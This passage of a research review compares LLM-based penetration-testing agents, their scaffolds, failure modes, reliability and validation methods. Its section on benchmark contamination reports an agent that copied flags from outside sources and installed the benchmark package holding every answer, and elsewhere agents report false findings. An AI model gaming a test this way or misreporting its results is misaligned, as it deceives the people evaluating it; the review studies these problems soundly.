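| Password attacks | 57% | 57% | 29% | 29% | 71% | 60% |
| Exploiting known flaws | 70% | 40% | 23% | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| After the break-in | 82% | 55% | 36% | 45% | 64% | 73% |
| Intercepting traffic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web attacks | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
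| Active Directory | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human interventions | 23 | 29 | 27 | 49 | 34 | 5 |

AutoAttacker and PenHeal are both modular and ran on the same model, but the number of interventions they needed differed widely, so modularity alone doesn't determine how much help a system needs. Huang and colleagues partly credit PenHeal's instructor.

The completion rate does not account for human help. AutoAttacker scored 100% on the Active Directory tasks, but 20 of its 49 human interventions occurred during those tasks, so that help may explain part of the score.

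Every system failed to intercept traffic between two machines, the one task that required reacting in real time. The models worked from text descriptions of the network and couldn't respond within a fraction of a second. They also tried techniques that the target's settings already blocked, and they missed login prompts in traffic they had captured. This is weak evidence of a general limit, because this task category contained only one technique. The paper also records no interactions for it, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the failed attempts.

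Huang and colleagues sort the failures into three modes:

- **Invented or malformed commands.** They blame ambiguous instructions for 57% of these, the model's output drifting off course for 30%, and random variation in that output for 13%.
- **Looping and lost context.** The usual cause was an instruction with no clear stopping point.
- **Poor adaptation to complex or real-time tasks.** They attribute half of these failures to useful information buried in long prompts, and 30% to the model's tendency to always give an answer.

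Nobody can observe most of these causes directly in a closed model such as GPT-4, so the percentages are best treated as the researchers' estimates. If the estimates are roughly right, many of the failures come from instructions and memory, which the scaffold supplies. Huang and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the type of architecture than on whether a system has certain capabilities.

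### Gains that add up to exactly 100%

To test this, they added five capabilities to the three hybrids. The table shows the reported gains in percentage points.

| Addition | What it does | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | Keeps earlier results available | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages | Passes results between modules in a fixed form | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
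| Conditional tool use | Blocks repeated or needless actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | Reorders goals when a step fails | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches for changes on the network | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Baseline plus all gains | | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The paper's appendix lists each addition by itself, which implies five separate effects, each measured against the same baseline. For example, AutoAttacker with only adaptive planning scores 53.0%, which is the baseline plus 27.1 points.

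Separate effects would be very unlikely to add up this neatly. Shared memory and structured messages both keep findings from getting lost, so some failed subtasks would succeed with either one added, and the sum would count those subtasks twice. Even if the sums were near 100% for other reasons, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all three to equal exactly 100.0%. If each sum were equally likely to be any tenth of a point within a ten-point range around 100, the chance would be about one in a million.

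The totals look more like someone divided each system's failures among five causes and credited each addition with fixing its share. The paper doesn't explain how it measured the gains or give the number of runs. It lists a "maximum" of 100% for each hybrid but reports no run with all five additions. The gains are therefore poor evidence of separate effects, and their sum doesn't justify predicting a perfect system. The same caution applies to the individual benefits of structured messages and adaptive planning.

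The hybrids' stated baselines also don't match their average completion rates. Averaging GPT-4's seven completion rates gives the paper's overall score of 72.7%, and the same method reproduces the overall scores for Claude and Gemini. But for the hybrids it gives 46.3%, 68.6% and 73.3%, far above the stated baselines of 25.9%, 41.2% and 52.1%.

Because of this discrepancy, the study can support either answer to the question of whether architecture or model matters more. With the stated baselines, every hybrid did much worse than the model it ran on, and the range across architectures was 47 points, wider than the 37-point range among the three models working alone. With the averages, PenHeal scores slightly higher than GPT-4, and the range across architectures falls to 27 points, narrower than the range among the models.

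### Five architectures on newer models

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-source systems with four models. The largest set of targets was 104 web-security puzzles published by XBOW. The table shows the percentage of these that each system solved, taking the best of three trials.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
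|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | 27 | 42 | 36 | 39 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 42 | 46 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | 39 | 39 |

The systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between the best and the worst narrowed only from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues describe this as a large convergence because the best system scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o but only 22.5% higher with GPT-5. However, this relative gap would shrink even if all the scores rose by the same number of points.

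The model's effect is easier to see. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised the five scores by an average of 11 points, about as much as switching from the worst architecture to the best.

The evidence for convergence is weaker still on the 13 practice machines from the original PentestGPT study. Deng and colleagues report that the systems broke into four to six machines with GPT-4o. With GPT-5, Cochise stayed at four while the others broke into seven or eight, so the gap between the best and worst systems doubled from two machines to four.

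Deng and colleagues' explanation for convergence is still plausible: many components compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. PentestGPT's parsing module condensed text because context windows were short. Other systems divided the work among agents because a single model followed long instructions unreliably, or supplied manuals because models lacked information about the tools. These components become less useful as models improve. Deng and colleagues think a useful architecture should instead address problems that come from the task itself, such as planning across ten or more steps.

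### Why agents fail

To identify those lasting problems, two researchers independently classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, and settled their disagreements. Of these failures, 42% were capability gaps, in which the agent chose a sensible approach but lacked a tool, got a command wrong or misread the output. The other 58% were complexity barriers, in which the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but lost track of how to proceed.

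Some runs failed because the agent forgot something it had found (18% of all failed runs), committed too early to one line of attack (16%), misjudged when to stop exploring and start attacking (12%), or completed separate steps without combining them (12%).

The mix of failures depended on the length of the attack. On the web puzzles, which usually take one to three steps, better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures. The researchers checked this by giving PentestGPT more documentation for its tools, which raised its score from 27% to 38%. On Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers where attacks take five to ten steps, 79% of the failures were complexity barriers.

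Deng and colleagues trace all the complexity barriers to agents' inability to judge how difficult a route will be while following it. An agent that can't tell whether a route needs three more steps or 30 has no good reason to leave it. The researchers say this problem hardly depends on the model, but their classification can't confirm that because they don't break down the 200 failures by model.

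### Putting a number on difficulty

Their own system, PentestGPT v2, estimates difficulty as it works. It uses a single agent and has a different design from the supervisor-and-executor version that Lovelace tested. The system keeps possible attacks in a tree and calculates a difficulty index for each branch from four quantities between 0 and 1:

- H, the estimated number of steps left, relative to the other branches
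- E, the strength of the evidence that the route will work
- C, the share of the context window already in use
- S, the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch

The index is 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

The agent gathers more information if the index is above 0.6 and attacks if it is below 0.3. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. The system abandons a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, but can return to it if a newly found password makes the route possible.

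Suppose half the context window is full. A long route with weak evidence and repeated failures might have H = 0.9, E = 0.3 and S = 0.2. Its index is 0.74, so the agent should investigate further before attacking. A short route with a confirmed weakness might have H = 0.2, E = 0.8 and S = 0.7. Its index is 0.28, so the agent should attack.

The evidence score follows a fixed scale, from 0.3 for a guess to 1.0 for something the agent has proved, such as a working password. The model's step estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average in a pilot study, but it was better at ranking routes from short to long, so the formula uses relative lengths.

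The system then chooses a branch by scoring each one as P + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5D, where P is the model's estimate of how promising the branch is, N is the total number of actions so far, n is the number taken on that branch, and D is the difficulty index. The middle term favours branches the agent has explored less.

The exact weights in the index don't seem to matter much. On 30 runs set aside for tuning, giving all four quantities equal weight produced a completion rate of 71.2%, compared with 73.8% for the chosen weights. Ignoring difficulty when choosing a branch lowered the rate to 68.4%.

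The difficulty index worked as intended on one hard practice machine. The original PentestGPT found a scrambled password and made 47 failed attempts to crack it without changing its approach. As PentestGPT v2's attempts failed, the index rose, and the system looked for and found another way past the login page.

### What each part of PentestGPT v2 added

Deng and colleagues started with a model that had only a command line and a simple prompt, then added the parts of their system one by one. All the results in this table come from GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

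| System | Web puzzles | Practice machines | GOAD servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from four older systems | 61% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Command line only | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Plus structured tools and reference material | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 of 5 |
| Plus tree search with difficulty assessment | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 of 5 |
| Plus memory outside the model | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 of 5 |

The second row supports the view that better models make scaffolds redundant. With this model, the four older systems solved between 50% and 61% of the web puzzles, about the same share as a bare command line.

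The last row supports the opposite view, that performance depends on the architecture. The new parts added 31 points with the model unchanged, a larger effect than architecture had in the comparison with GPT-4o. The best score was 91%, with Claude Opus 4.5.

Nearly half of that gain came from better tools, which Deng and colleagues describe as careful engineering with no new technique. They compared their system with rivals that used default settings and kept their original tools. They also added tree search and difficulty assessment together, so the experiment can't show how well an ordinary tree search would have done. In their introduction, they report that difficulty assessment cut complexity-barrier failures from 58% to 27%, but they give no further details of that test.

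PentestGPT v2 also did well on machines with no published solutions. In a 2025 HackTheBox season, it solved 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the hardest category.

The difficulty index can't distinguish a hopeless route from an unfamiliar one. One practice machine ran a custom game protocol with no public documentation. PentestGPT v2 correctly identified the service, but after three failed attempts to find a flaw in it, abandoned the route it needed. Deng and colleagues concluded that this type of invention was beyond current models. Ten months later, the Astra models were designing their own experiments and building tools on AISI's Zero Energy range.

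### Thirteen frameworks against two plain agents

The largest comparison on one model is in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, by Jiaren Peng and colleagues. They ran 13 open-source testing frameworks on DeepSeek v3.2, along with two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Kimi CLI. The coding agents received only a short prompt and ordinary tools. Each system attempted 22 of XBOW's web puzzles twice, earning two points for solving an easy one, three for a medium one and five for a hard one, up to a maximum of 130.

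The frameworks scored between 18 and 88. The plain agents scored 72 with Kimi CLI and 69 with Claude Code, and nine of the 13 specialised frameworks scored lower than both. A version of PentestGPT that others had modified to run by itself came last.

A poor scaffold hurt performance more than a good one helped. The best framework scored 16 points higher than the better plain agent, and the worst scored 54 points lower.

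Peng and colleagues read more than 1,500 logs to find out why. One framework had three planners that gave its executor conflicting advice. Another, Tinyctfer, ran on Claude Code but made the model write a Python script for tests that plain Claude Code did with a single command. Tinyctfer scored 68, one point lower than plain Claude Code. Several others discarded findings too early when they shortened their records.

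The winner, CTFSOLVER, avoided most of these problems by limiting communication between its agents. One agent explores the website and suggests several lines of attack. Others then pursue these in parallel, and the system can stop them all when one succeeds. This resembles several single agents running side by side more than a closely coordinated team.

Reference material often lowered scores as well. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six frameworks, four of the frameworks improved. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, because its example passwords had led the agent to fixate on the wrong patterns. The two frameworks that got worse lost only four and six points. Differences of a few points could be chance, since each puzzle was attempted only twice and one extra success on a hard puzzle is worth five points. But Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that removing documents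 from HPTSA, run with GPT-4, reduced its success. Newer models may need such material less, although its quality matters too.

### The best scaffold depends on the model

Peng and colleagues then ran CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition, a framework built on Kimi CLI, with five different models.

| Model | XBow-Competition | CTFSOLVER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 84 |
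| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 68 | 91 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 74 |

Switching from DeepSeek v3.2 to Opus 4.6 raised one framework's score by 22 points and the other's by 18. Both gains are slightly larger than CTFSOLVER's 16-point lead over the better plain agent. But a newer model didn't always help. GPT-5.2 scored well on general benchmarks but came last in both frameworks.

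GPT-5.2 failed partly because its behaviour didn't suit the XBow-Competition framework, which ends the test at any turn in which the model doesn't use a tool. GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped to summarise after about 20 of the 100 allowed rounds, and this ended the run.

The two frameworks ranked in the opposite order with Gemini 3.1 Pro. CTFSOLVER allowed each agent relatively few rounds, and Gemini sometimes ran out when it was close to a solution. Opus 4.6 was the only model to use a helper agent that had always been available in XBow-Competition, and the helper completed the attack on one hard puzzle.

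These results make it hard to attribute a fixed share of performance to the model and the rest to the architecture. A stopping rule that is harmless with one model can severely hurt performance with another. Peng and colleagues changed the model in only two frameworks, so their study can't show whether a plain agent running on Opus 4.6 would have matched CTFSOLVER.

### Why coding studies disagree

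The same dispute exists in software engineering, where there is more data. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results from coding agents. Depending on the scaffold, scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% with GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 inside one scaffold raised its score from 49.0% to 73.2%. These results suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold, and increasingly so.

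*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On a harder coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other with a standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold of a single model moved its score by about twice as much.

Both can be right, because the first comparison covers models from different generations, which vary widely in ability, while the second covers leading models from about the same time, which are similar in ability. A buyer choosing between this year's best models may gain more from a better scaffold, but a user of a two-year-old model would probably gain more from replacing it.

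Architectures with similar success rates can also differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most eight points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. However, tokens used per solved task varied by up to 40 times. The same could be true of penetration testing, where Wang and colleagues' CHECKMATE completed tasks for less than half of Claude Code's cost.

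### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) ask this question directly and observe that simpler scaffolds with more capable models have gradually replaced complicated early ones. Their scaffold has 630 lines of code, compared with about 4,900 in the core of Incalmo and 9,100 in CAI. Its planner keeps a task tree like the original PentestGPT's and hands each task to a new executor, whose memory is cleared when it finishes.

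Cochise ran five times on the GOAD network with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. With each model, Cochise took over all three of the network's domains (groups of machines and accounts under common administration) in three of the five runs. It compromised accounts more than twice as fast with Opus, but each compromised account cost about seven times as much.

This result fits poorly with Deng and colleagues' theory, because Cochise has no difficulty index and GOAD was their main example of a network where agents need one. It also fits poorly with the idea that only the model matters. Deng and colleagues had tested an earlier version of Cochise with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and it took over only two of the five servers. The two studies measured different things, and the later runs may have had more time, but a new model can't explain the improvement.

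Some scaffolding still seemed necessary on GOAD. In pilot runs, a minimal coding agent called mini-SWE-agent broke in but didn't progress through the network. Happe and Cito warn against generalising from this, since it was one agent with one model. They also expect tasks to need less scaffolding as models improve.

Scaffolds can also be combined. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) runs several of them, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and CAI, on one fixed model, and concludes that a combination is better than any single scaffold. If two scaffolds each solve 60% of tasks, together they will solve 84% if their successes are independent, but only 60% if they solve the same tasks. Repeated attempts with one scaffold can also solve new tasks, so a fair comparison gives the single scaffold the same total budget as the combination.

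The parts of an architecture that make up for a model's weaknesses seem likely to keep becoming less useful. With GPT-5.2, the older architectures had almost no advantage over a command line, and a simple loop may have been enough for Mythos Preview to complete The Last Ones. PentestGPT v2's large advantage could fade too, but nobody has published a test of it with the models of late 2026.

Even so, a scaffold can do more than raise a leading model's score. Some organisations can't send confidential data to an outside company and have to run smaller models themselves, and these models benefit more from help with planning and commands. Incalmo, for instance, succeeded with small models as well as large ones. A scaffold can also provide the consistent logs that researchers need to compare runs.

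Safety may be the most lasting reason that architecture matters. All of an agent's actions pass through its scaffold, so a developer can record them, block them or require a person's approval there. Cochise keeps its program and logs on a separate computer from the one where the agent runs commands, so the agent can't rewrite the logs. This separation would be more important with a more capable model.

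## How reliable are the agent's steps and its findings?

If a penetration test has seven independent stages and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). With a perfect check after each stage and one retry allowed, a stage fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of completing the whole test then rises to 93%.

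That is a large gain for a modest amount of extra work, but it requires a check that is never wrong and a second attempt that is as likely to succeed as the first. The overall success rate drops to 67% if the check detects only half of the failures, or to 70% if the check is perfect but the retry works only half the time. A retry is likely to do worse than the first attempt when the same model tries again with the same information, because whatever caused the first failure is still there.

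Real errors also cluster. An agent that gets every stage right on nine networks out of ten, and every stage wrong on the tenth, also has a 90% success rate at each stage. But it completes the whole test 90% of the time, nearly twice the rate predicted by multiplying the stage scores, and retries won't help it on the tenth network. Multiplying stage scores can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how often an agent completes the test.

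### What gets lost between stages

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and divided an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access to a machine after breaking in). They found that agents can handle individual stages but often lose track of credentials, sessions and routes from one stage to the next (Markovic, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, 2026). An agent may keep using out-of-date information or file a password under the wrong machine. The researchers blame most failures in lateral movement on an outdated picture of the network.

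An agent can make this kind of mistake even after completing every earlier stage correctly. It might log in as an administrator, let the session expire, and then conclude from an "access denied" message that the next server is well protected. A check on the login stage would have found nothing wrong. The researchers therefore want systems to record where each password came from, who owns it, where the agent may try it and when it expires.

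GPT-6 Astra's long, successful runs on AISI's Zero Energy range show that agents don't inevitably lose track. Many of the studies in the review used much weaker models.

One of the review's main pieces of evidence is *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which an end-to-end pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs. The figure is dated because the pipeline ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) covers a later experiment with 19 models and 300 controlled servers, in which the best success rate was 69.3%. The two experiments used different targets, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much agents have improved.

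PentestEval is still useful for showing how errors at one stage affect later stages. Yang and colleagues built 12 vulnerable web systems and had security experts work out the right answer at each stage. They ran their pipeline three times on each system, then repeated the experiment after replacing some of the model's intermediate answers with the experts'.

| Answers supplied by experts | Successful runs |
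|---|---|
| None | 11 of 36 (31%) |
| Which weaknesses might exist | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Also which of them apply to this target | 19 of 36 (53%) |
| Also which one to attack next | 24 of 36 (67%) |

Correcting only the first of these answers turned seven failed runs into successes, so the later stages in those runs could work once they had the right material. The last row shows a separate problem, which is that GPT-4o failed to produce a working attack in a third of the runs even when the experts had made every decision.

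About half of the errors in deciding which weaknesses applied came from misreading version numbers, which ordinary code could compare without error. For example, models judged that version 5.0.20 of a program fell outside the range 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 when the range was written in mathematical symbols, but got it right when the same range was written in words.

The benchmark also shows that multiplying the scores for each step, as in the opening arithmetic, can be misleading. GPT-4o scored 0.39 for gathering weaknesses, 0.65 for filtering them, 0.27 for prioritising them and 0.27 for writing attacks that worked. The product is about 2%, far below the 31% that the pipeline achieved. The first three scores measure agreement with the experts, but an attacker needs only one route that works, so a mediocre list of weaknesses may be enough to break in.

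Existing systems did no better than this simple pipeline unless a person helped. With the same language model, the original PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs with human testers and 31% when software replaced the testers. VulnBot succeeded in 6% and PentestAgent in 3%, both below the 11% for Nuclei, a scanner that uses prepared templates and no language model.

### Two generations of PentestGPT

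Lovelace compared the human-relayed version of PentestGPT, running the open model Kimi K2.5, with the autonomous version, running Claude Opus 4.8. The targets were three public practice machines called Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll. For Bob and Tr0ll, Lovelace drew up 14-step checklists from published solutions and gave credit for a step only when the transcript contained direct evidence of it. Metasploitable 2 has no checklist because it has many separate weaknesses and no single intended route.

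| Target | System | Trials solved | Checklist steps completed | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Human-relayed, Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 5 | No checklist | Not metered |
| Metasploitable 2 | Autonomous, Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | No checklist | $0.82 |
| Bob | Human-relayed, Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 1 | 7 of 14 | Not metered |
| Bob | Autonomous, Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 | $5.99 |
| Tr0ll | Human-relayed, Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 2 | 9 and 7 of 14 | Not metered |
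| Tr0ll | Autonomous, Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | 14 of 14 | $3.60 |

The autonomous system was also much faster. It finished Bob in about 27 minutes on average, while Kimi stalled after 156 minutes of reasoning, not counting the time the operator needed to run commands.

The model, the scaffold, the degree of autonomy and the memory design all changed together, so we can't tell from these results which of them made the difference. Kimi ran only in the older scaffold and Claude only in the newer one. The comparison is still good evidence that the newer combination is better, and that an open model on university hardware can get about halfway through an attack but not finish it.

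The perfect scores also need some care, because a system that succeeds only 37% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all three trials. Lovelace also excluded trials that ended because of crashes, provider interruptions or a budget that ran out while the agent was still making progress. That is reasonable for measuring how well an agent reasons, but crashes also matter to a client paying for a test.

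### Extra memory and a longer target

Lovelace also tested the common explanation that agents fail in long tests because they forget what they have already found. Both systems got an extra set of notes on the parts of the target they had examined. In the autonomous system, ordinary code copied each new observation into the notes, and the supervisor could consult them before asking for more exploration. In the human-relayed system, the model wrote the notes itself in every cycle.

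The notes didn't improve the success rate anywhere. On Bob, the supervisor consulted them in 16 of its 27 decisions, and the average cost fell by one cent. Lovelace tried the human-relayed version only on Metasploitable 2, where the notes nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds.

On Tr0ll, the autonomous system averaged 6.3 decisions with the notes and 9.0 without them, but with only three trials in each condition, the gap could easily be chance. The system also never repeated a task with the same objective in either condition, so there was no repeated work for the notes to prevent. The experiment mostly shows that extra memory doesn't help an agent that isn't forgetting anything.

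In a human-relayed trial on Tr0ll, Kimi forgot its earlier analysis and spent roughly the first two-thirds of the run redoing it as if it were new. Notes might have helped, but Lovelace never tried them on that target with that system. The trial finally stalled, however, because the model misread a clue. In the other two stalled trials, the model kept trying variations of an approach that wasn't working, even though it already had information pointing to a better one.

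Lovelace tested the autonomous system on a longer attack by running it three times on Enigma, a HackTheBox machine, with the newer Claude Opus 5 and no added notes. Each run was limited to 60 decisions, and none gained access to the machine. The planner created between 56 and 59 tasks per run, almost all for mapping or testing the target. Two of the final records contained no exploitation tasks, and the third contained four, all of which failed.

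Here too, the planner kept track of its earlier work. It returned to the target's two exposed services 20 to 25 times per run, but always with a new objective and after recording new evidence. It repeatedly divided the work into smaller tasks and rarely committed to an attack.

Lovelace suspects that planning limits these agents more than memory does. That fits the Enigma runs and the finding by Deng and colleagues that forgetting accounted for only 18% of failed runs. The San Bernardino review contradicts this less than it seems to, because PentestGPT's controller already keeps a permanent record outside the model. A system without such a record might well fail from forgetting before it fails from poor planning.

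### The same agent, different results

So far, reliability has meant whether the agent gains access to the target. A client also needs to know whether a second run would report the same weaknesses, whether those weaknesses are real, and how many others the agent missed. These are separate problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

Happe and Cito report that the same system finds different attack routes in different runs against the same test network. They also cite an experiment in which reformatting the background information given to GPT-3.5, without changing its content, shifted results by up to 40%. That model is very old, but developers should probably still retest an agent after reformatting its prompt.

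Systems with the same average success rate can differ widely in how consistent they are from run to run. In PentestEval, the simple pipeline and the automated PentestGPT both succeeded in 31% of runs. The pipeline solved three systems every time and one some of the time, while PentestGPT solved one every time and five some of the time. A single run would give a client a fair idea of what the pipeline could do, but the client would need several runs to know what PentestGPT could do.

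Many benchmarks count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which hides the variation between attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt will solve a task at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, but it will succeed in all three less than 3% of the time.

Running the agent repeatedly makes it more likely to find a flaw, unless the model always overlooks that flaw. Sean Heelan's search of the Linux kernel found a real flaw in 8 of 100 runs. At that rate, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and it takes 28 runs to reach 90%. But repeated runs cost money, and each one can add false reports to sort through. Happe and Cito also point out that repeated runs could give away a test that is supposed to be covert.

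The cost of a single run also varies, from $1.84 to $10.28 across Lovelace's three ordinary runs on Bob. All three began with the same break-in, but the agent then took different routes to administrator access. This matters when a client fixes a weakness and asks for a retest. If the agent takes another route, neither success nor failure shows whether the fix worked. To test the fix, someone has to repeat the original attack.

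### Findings that aren't real

The San Bernardino researchers found that agents often take plausible-looking output as proof that an action worked. The researchers recommend against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded. A model that misunderstands the output while attacking will probably misunderstand it in the same way while judging. Agents also report false findings outside the laboratory, as ARTEMIS did when researchers ran it on a live network.

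An automated validator checks a claim by looking for an effect that only a real weakness could produce. For example, before the test, the client can put a random string in a server file that only administrators can open. If the agent reports that it can read private files and returns the string, ordinary code can confirm the match without interpreting the model's prose. Google's Project Naptime, a 2024 research system that Happe and Cito describe, similarly used an external environment to verify the vulnerabilities its model found.

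Independent reproduction goes further by repeating the attack. The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a commercial product, Pentera Apps, that produces scripts for replaying its attacks. Such a script lets someone repeat an attack without having the model find it again, so it is also useful for retesting a fix. Reproduction is strongest when a different tester, working only from the written report, repeats the attack on a fresh copy of the system.

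The fresh copy matters because an agent can create the weakness it reports. If it loosens a file's permissions early in a test and later finds that anyone can read the file, a replay on the same machine will confirm the finding. The San Bernardino researchers want agents to restore every file, service and permission they change, and want evaluations to measure how well agents do this. Restoring them would reduce this problem and protect the client.

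Replaying an attack can't correct a bad test of success. If a script treats any normal-looking web page as proof of a break-in, it will report success on every replay. A replay can also fail when the weakness is real, for example because a password has expired or the flaw depends on precise timing.

Strict validation therefore loses some real weaknesses. In PentestEval, an average of 39% of the candidate weaknesses that models gathered matched the experts' list. Suppose a validator receives 100 such candidates, accepts 90% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. It will pass about 35 real weaknesses and three false ones. This makes the report much more trustworthy, but leaves out about four real weaknesses.

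### Weaknesses that nobody reports

A validator can check only the findings that the agent reports, so missed weaknesses are harder to notice than false findings. They are probably also more dangerous, because a client may take a short report as a sign that the system is secure.

PentestEval tested models at the stage where they search for candidate weaknesses. On average, 39% of a model's candidates were real (a precision of 0.39), and the model found 45% of the real weaknesses (a recall of 0.45). For example, a model with those scores might list 23 candidates for a system with 20 real weaknesses. Nine candidates would be real, 14 would be false, and the model would miss 11 real weaknesses.

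These scores describe a list of leads, so they aren't the error rates of a finished report. At this stage poor recall does more harm than poor precision, because an agent can discard a false lead by trying it and failing, but it won't try a weakness that isn't on the list. Claude 3.7 had the best recall, at 0.71, but more than half of its leads were wrong. Qwen-Plus had the best precision, at 0.58, but missed more than half of the real weaknesses.

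The models were especially bad at finding weaknesses without an entry in the public CVE catalogue, such as weak passwords and misconfigurations, and identified only 17% of them. On one system, most of the models researched the framework underneath a reporting program and missed well-documented flaws in the program itself. On another, none of them identified a flaw that had never been public, which is unsurprising because they were searching public sources.

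All nine models are now old. The Astra models' original research on Zero Energy suggests that newer models are much better at finding undocumented flaws, but success on a range doesn't measure recall, because a model may need only one weakness to take over the network.

On a practice system, researchers can count the weaknesses an agent missed because they know what is there. Nobody has the full list for a client's network, but two separate runs can give a rough estimate of the total. If one run finds ten real weaknesses, another finds eight, and four appear in both, the estimated total is about 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4). Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the runs are independent, but two runs of the same model tend to miss the same weaknesses, which makes their findings overlap too much and the estimate too low. Using a different model or a human tester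 for the second run would give a better estimate.

### Solutions the agent already knew

A validator can also accept a correct answer that the agent got without solving the challenge, such as a capture-the-flag answer that was in the model's training text or on a website.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared agents' performance on old puzzles with their performance on unreleased puzzles in live contests. They ran two agents with each of three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave each combination up to three attempts per puzzle. The average success rate was 14.4% on 180 old puzzles from NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in five live contests held in 2025.

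The old puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, so memorisation is probably part of the explanation. The live puzzles may also have been harder. Contest ratings suggest that the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty, but the ratings are crude, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, which suggests that an inflated benchmark may still be useful for ranking models. However, only a few live puzzles separated the three models.

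Lee and colleagues also told one agent to rely on its own reasoning rather than prior knowledge of the puzzle. With the two models they tested this way, its success rate on the old puzzles fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They see this as a sign that many of its successes came from remembered solutions. The instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of memorisation.

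The evidence of copying is more direct. When the researchers gave the agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in eight it followed a published solution. In one case, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. The agent was looking up the answers during the test, although the survey by He and colleagues lists these cases as memorisation.

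A program that only compares flags would have accepted those copied answers. To catch them, someone also has to check how the agent got the flag. Blocking web access would prevent the copying, but human testers often look things up, so an agent without a search tool may do worse than it would in a real test.

Lovelace's results have the same weakness, because Bob, Tr0ll and Metasploitable 2 all have public solutions and a checklist can't show whether an agent worked out a step or remembered it. This is less of a problem for PentestEval because Yang and colleagues built customised systems and kept the answers private. They also found that models didn't do consistently better on flaws that were public before the models' training ended.

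Remembering published flaws is a legitimate skill because it helps a tester recognise vulnerable programs on a client's network, where remembering where a puzzle's author hid the flag would be useless. New, private targets are the best way to tell these two kinds of memory apart. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is strong evidence partly because that range had no published solution to remember.

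## What has happened when these systems were used on live networks?

Few researchers have tested agents on live networks, where there is no published solution for an agent to remember and an agent could disrupt users' work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough attempt, in which ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same university network.

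Gray Swan, a company that took part in the research, reports in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that the target was Stanford's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, or sections, five of which could be reached only through a private connection. The university already scanned it for weaknesses every month and enforced strict rules on software updates.

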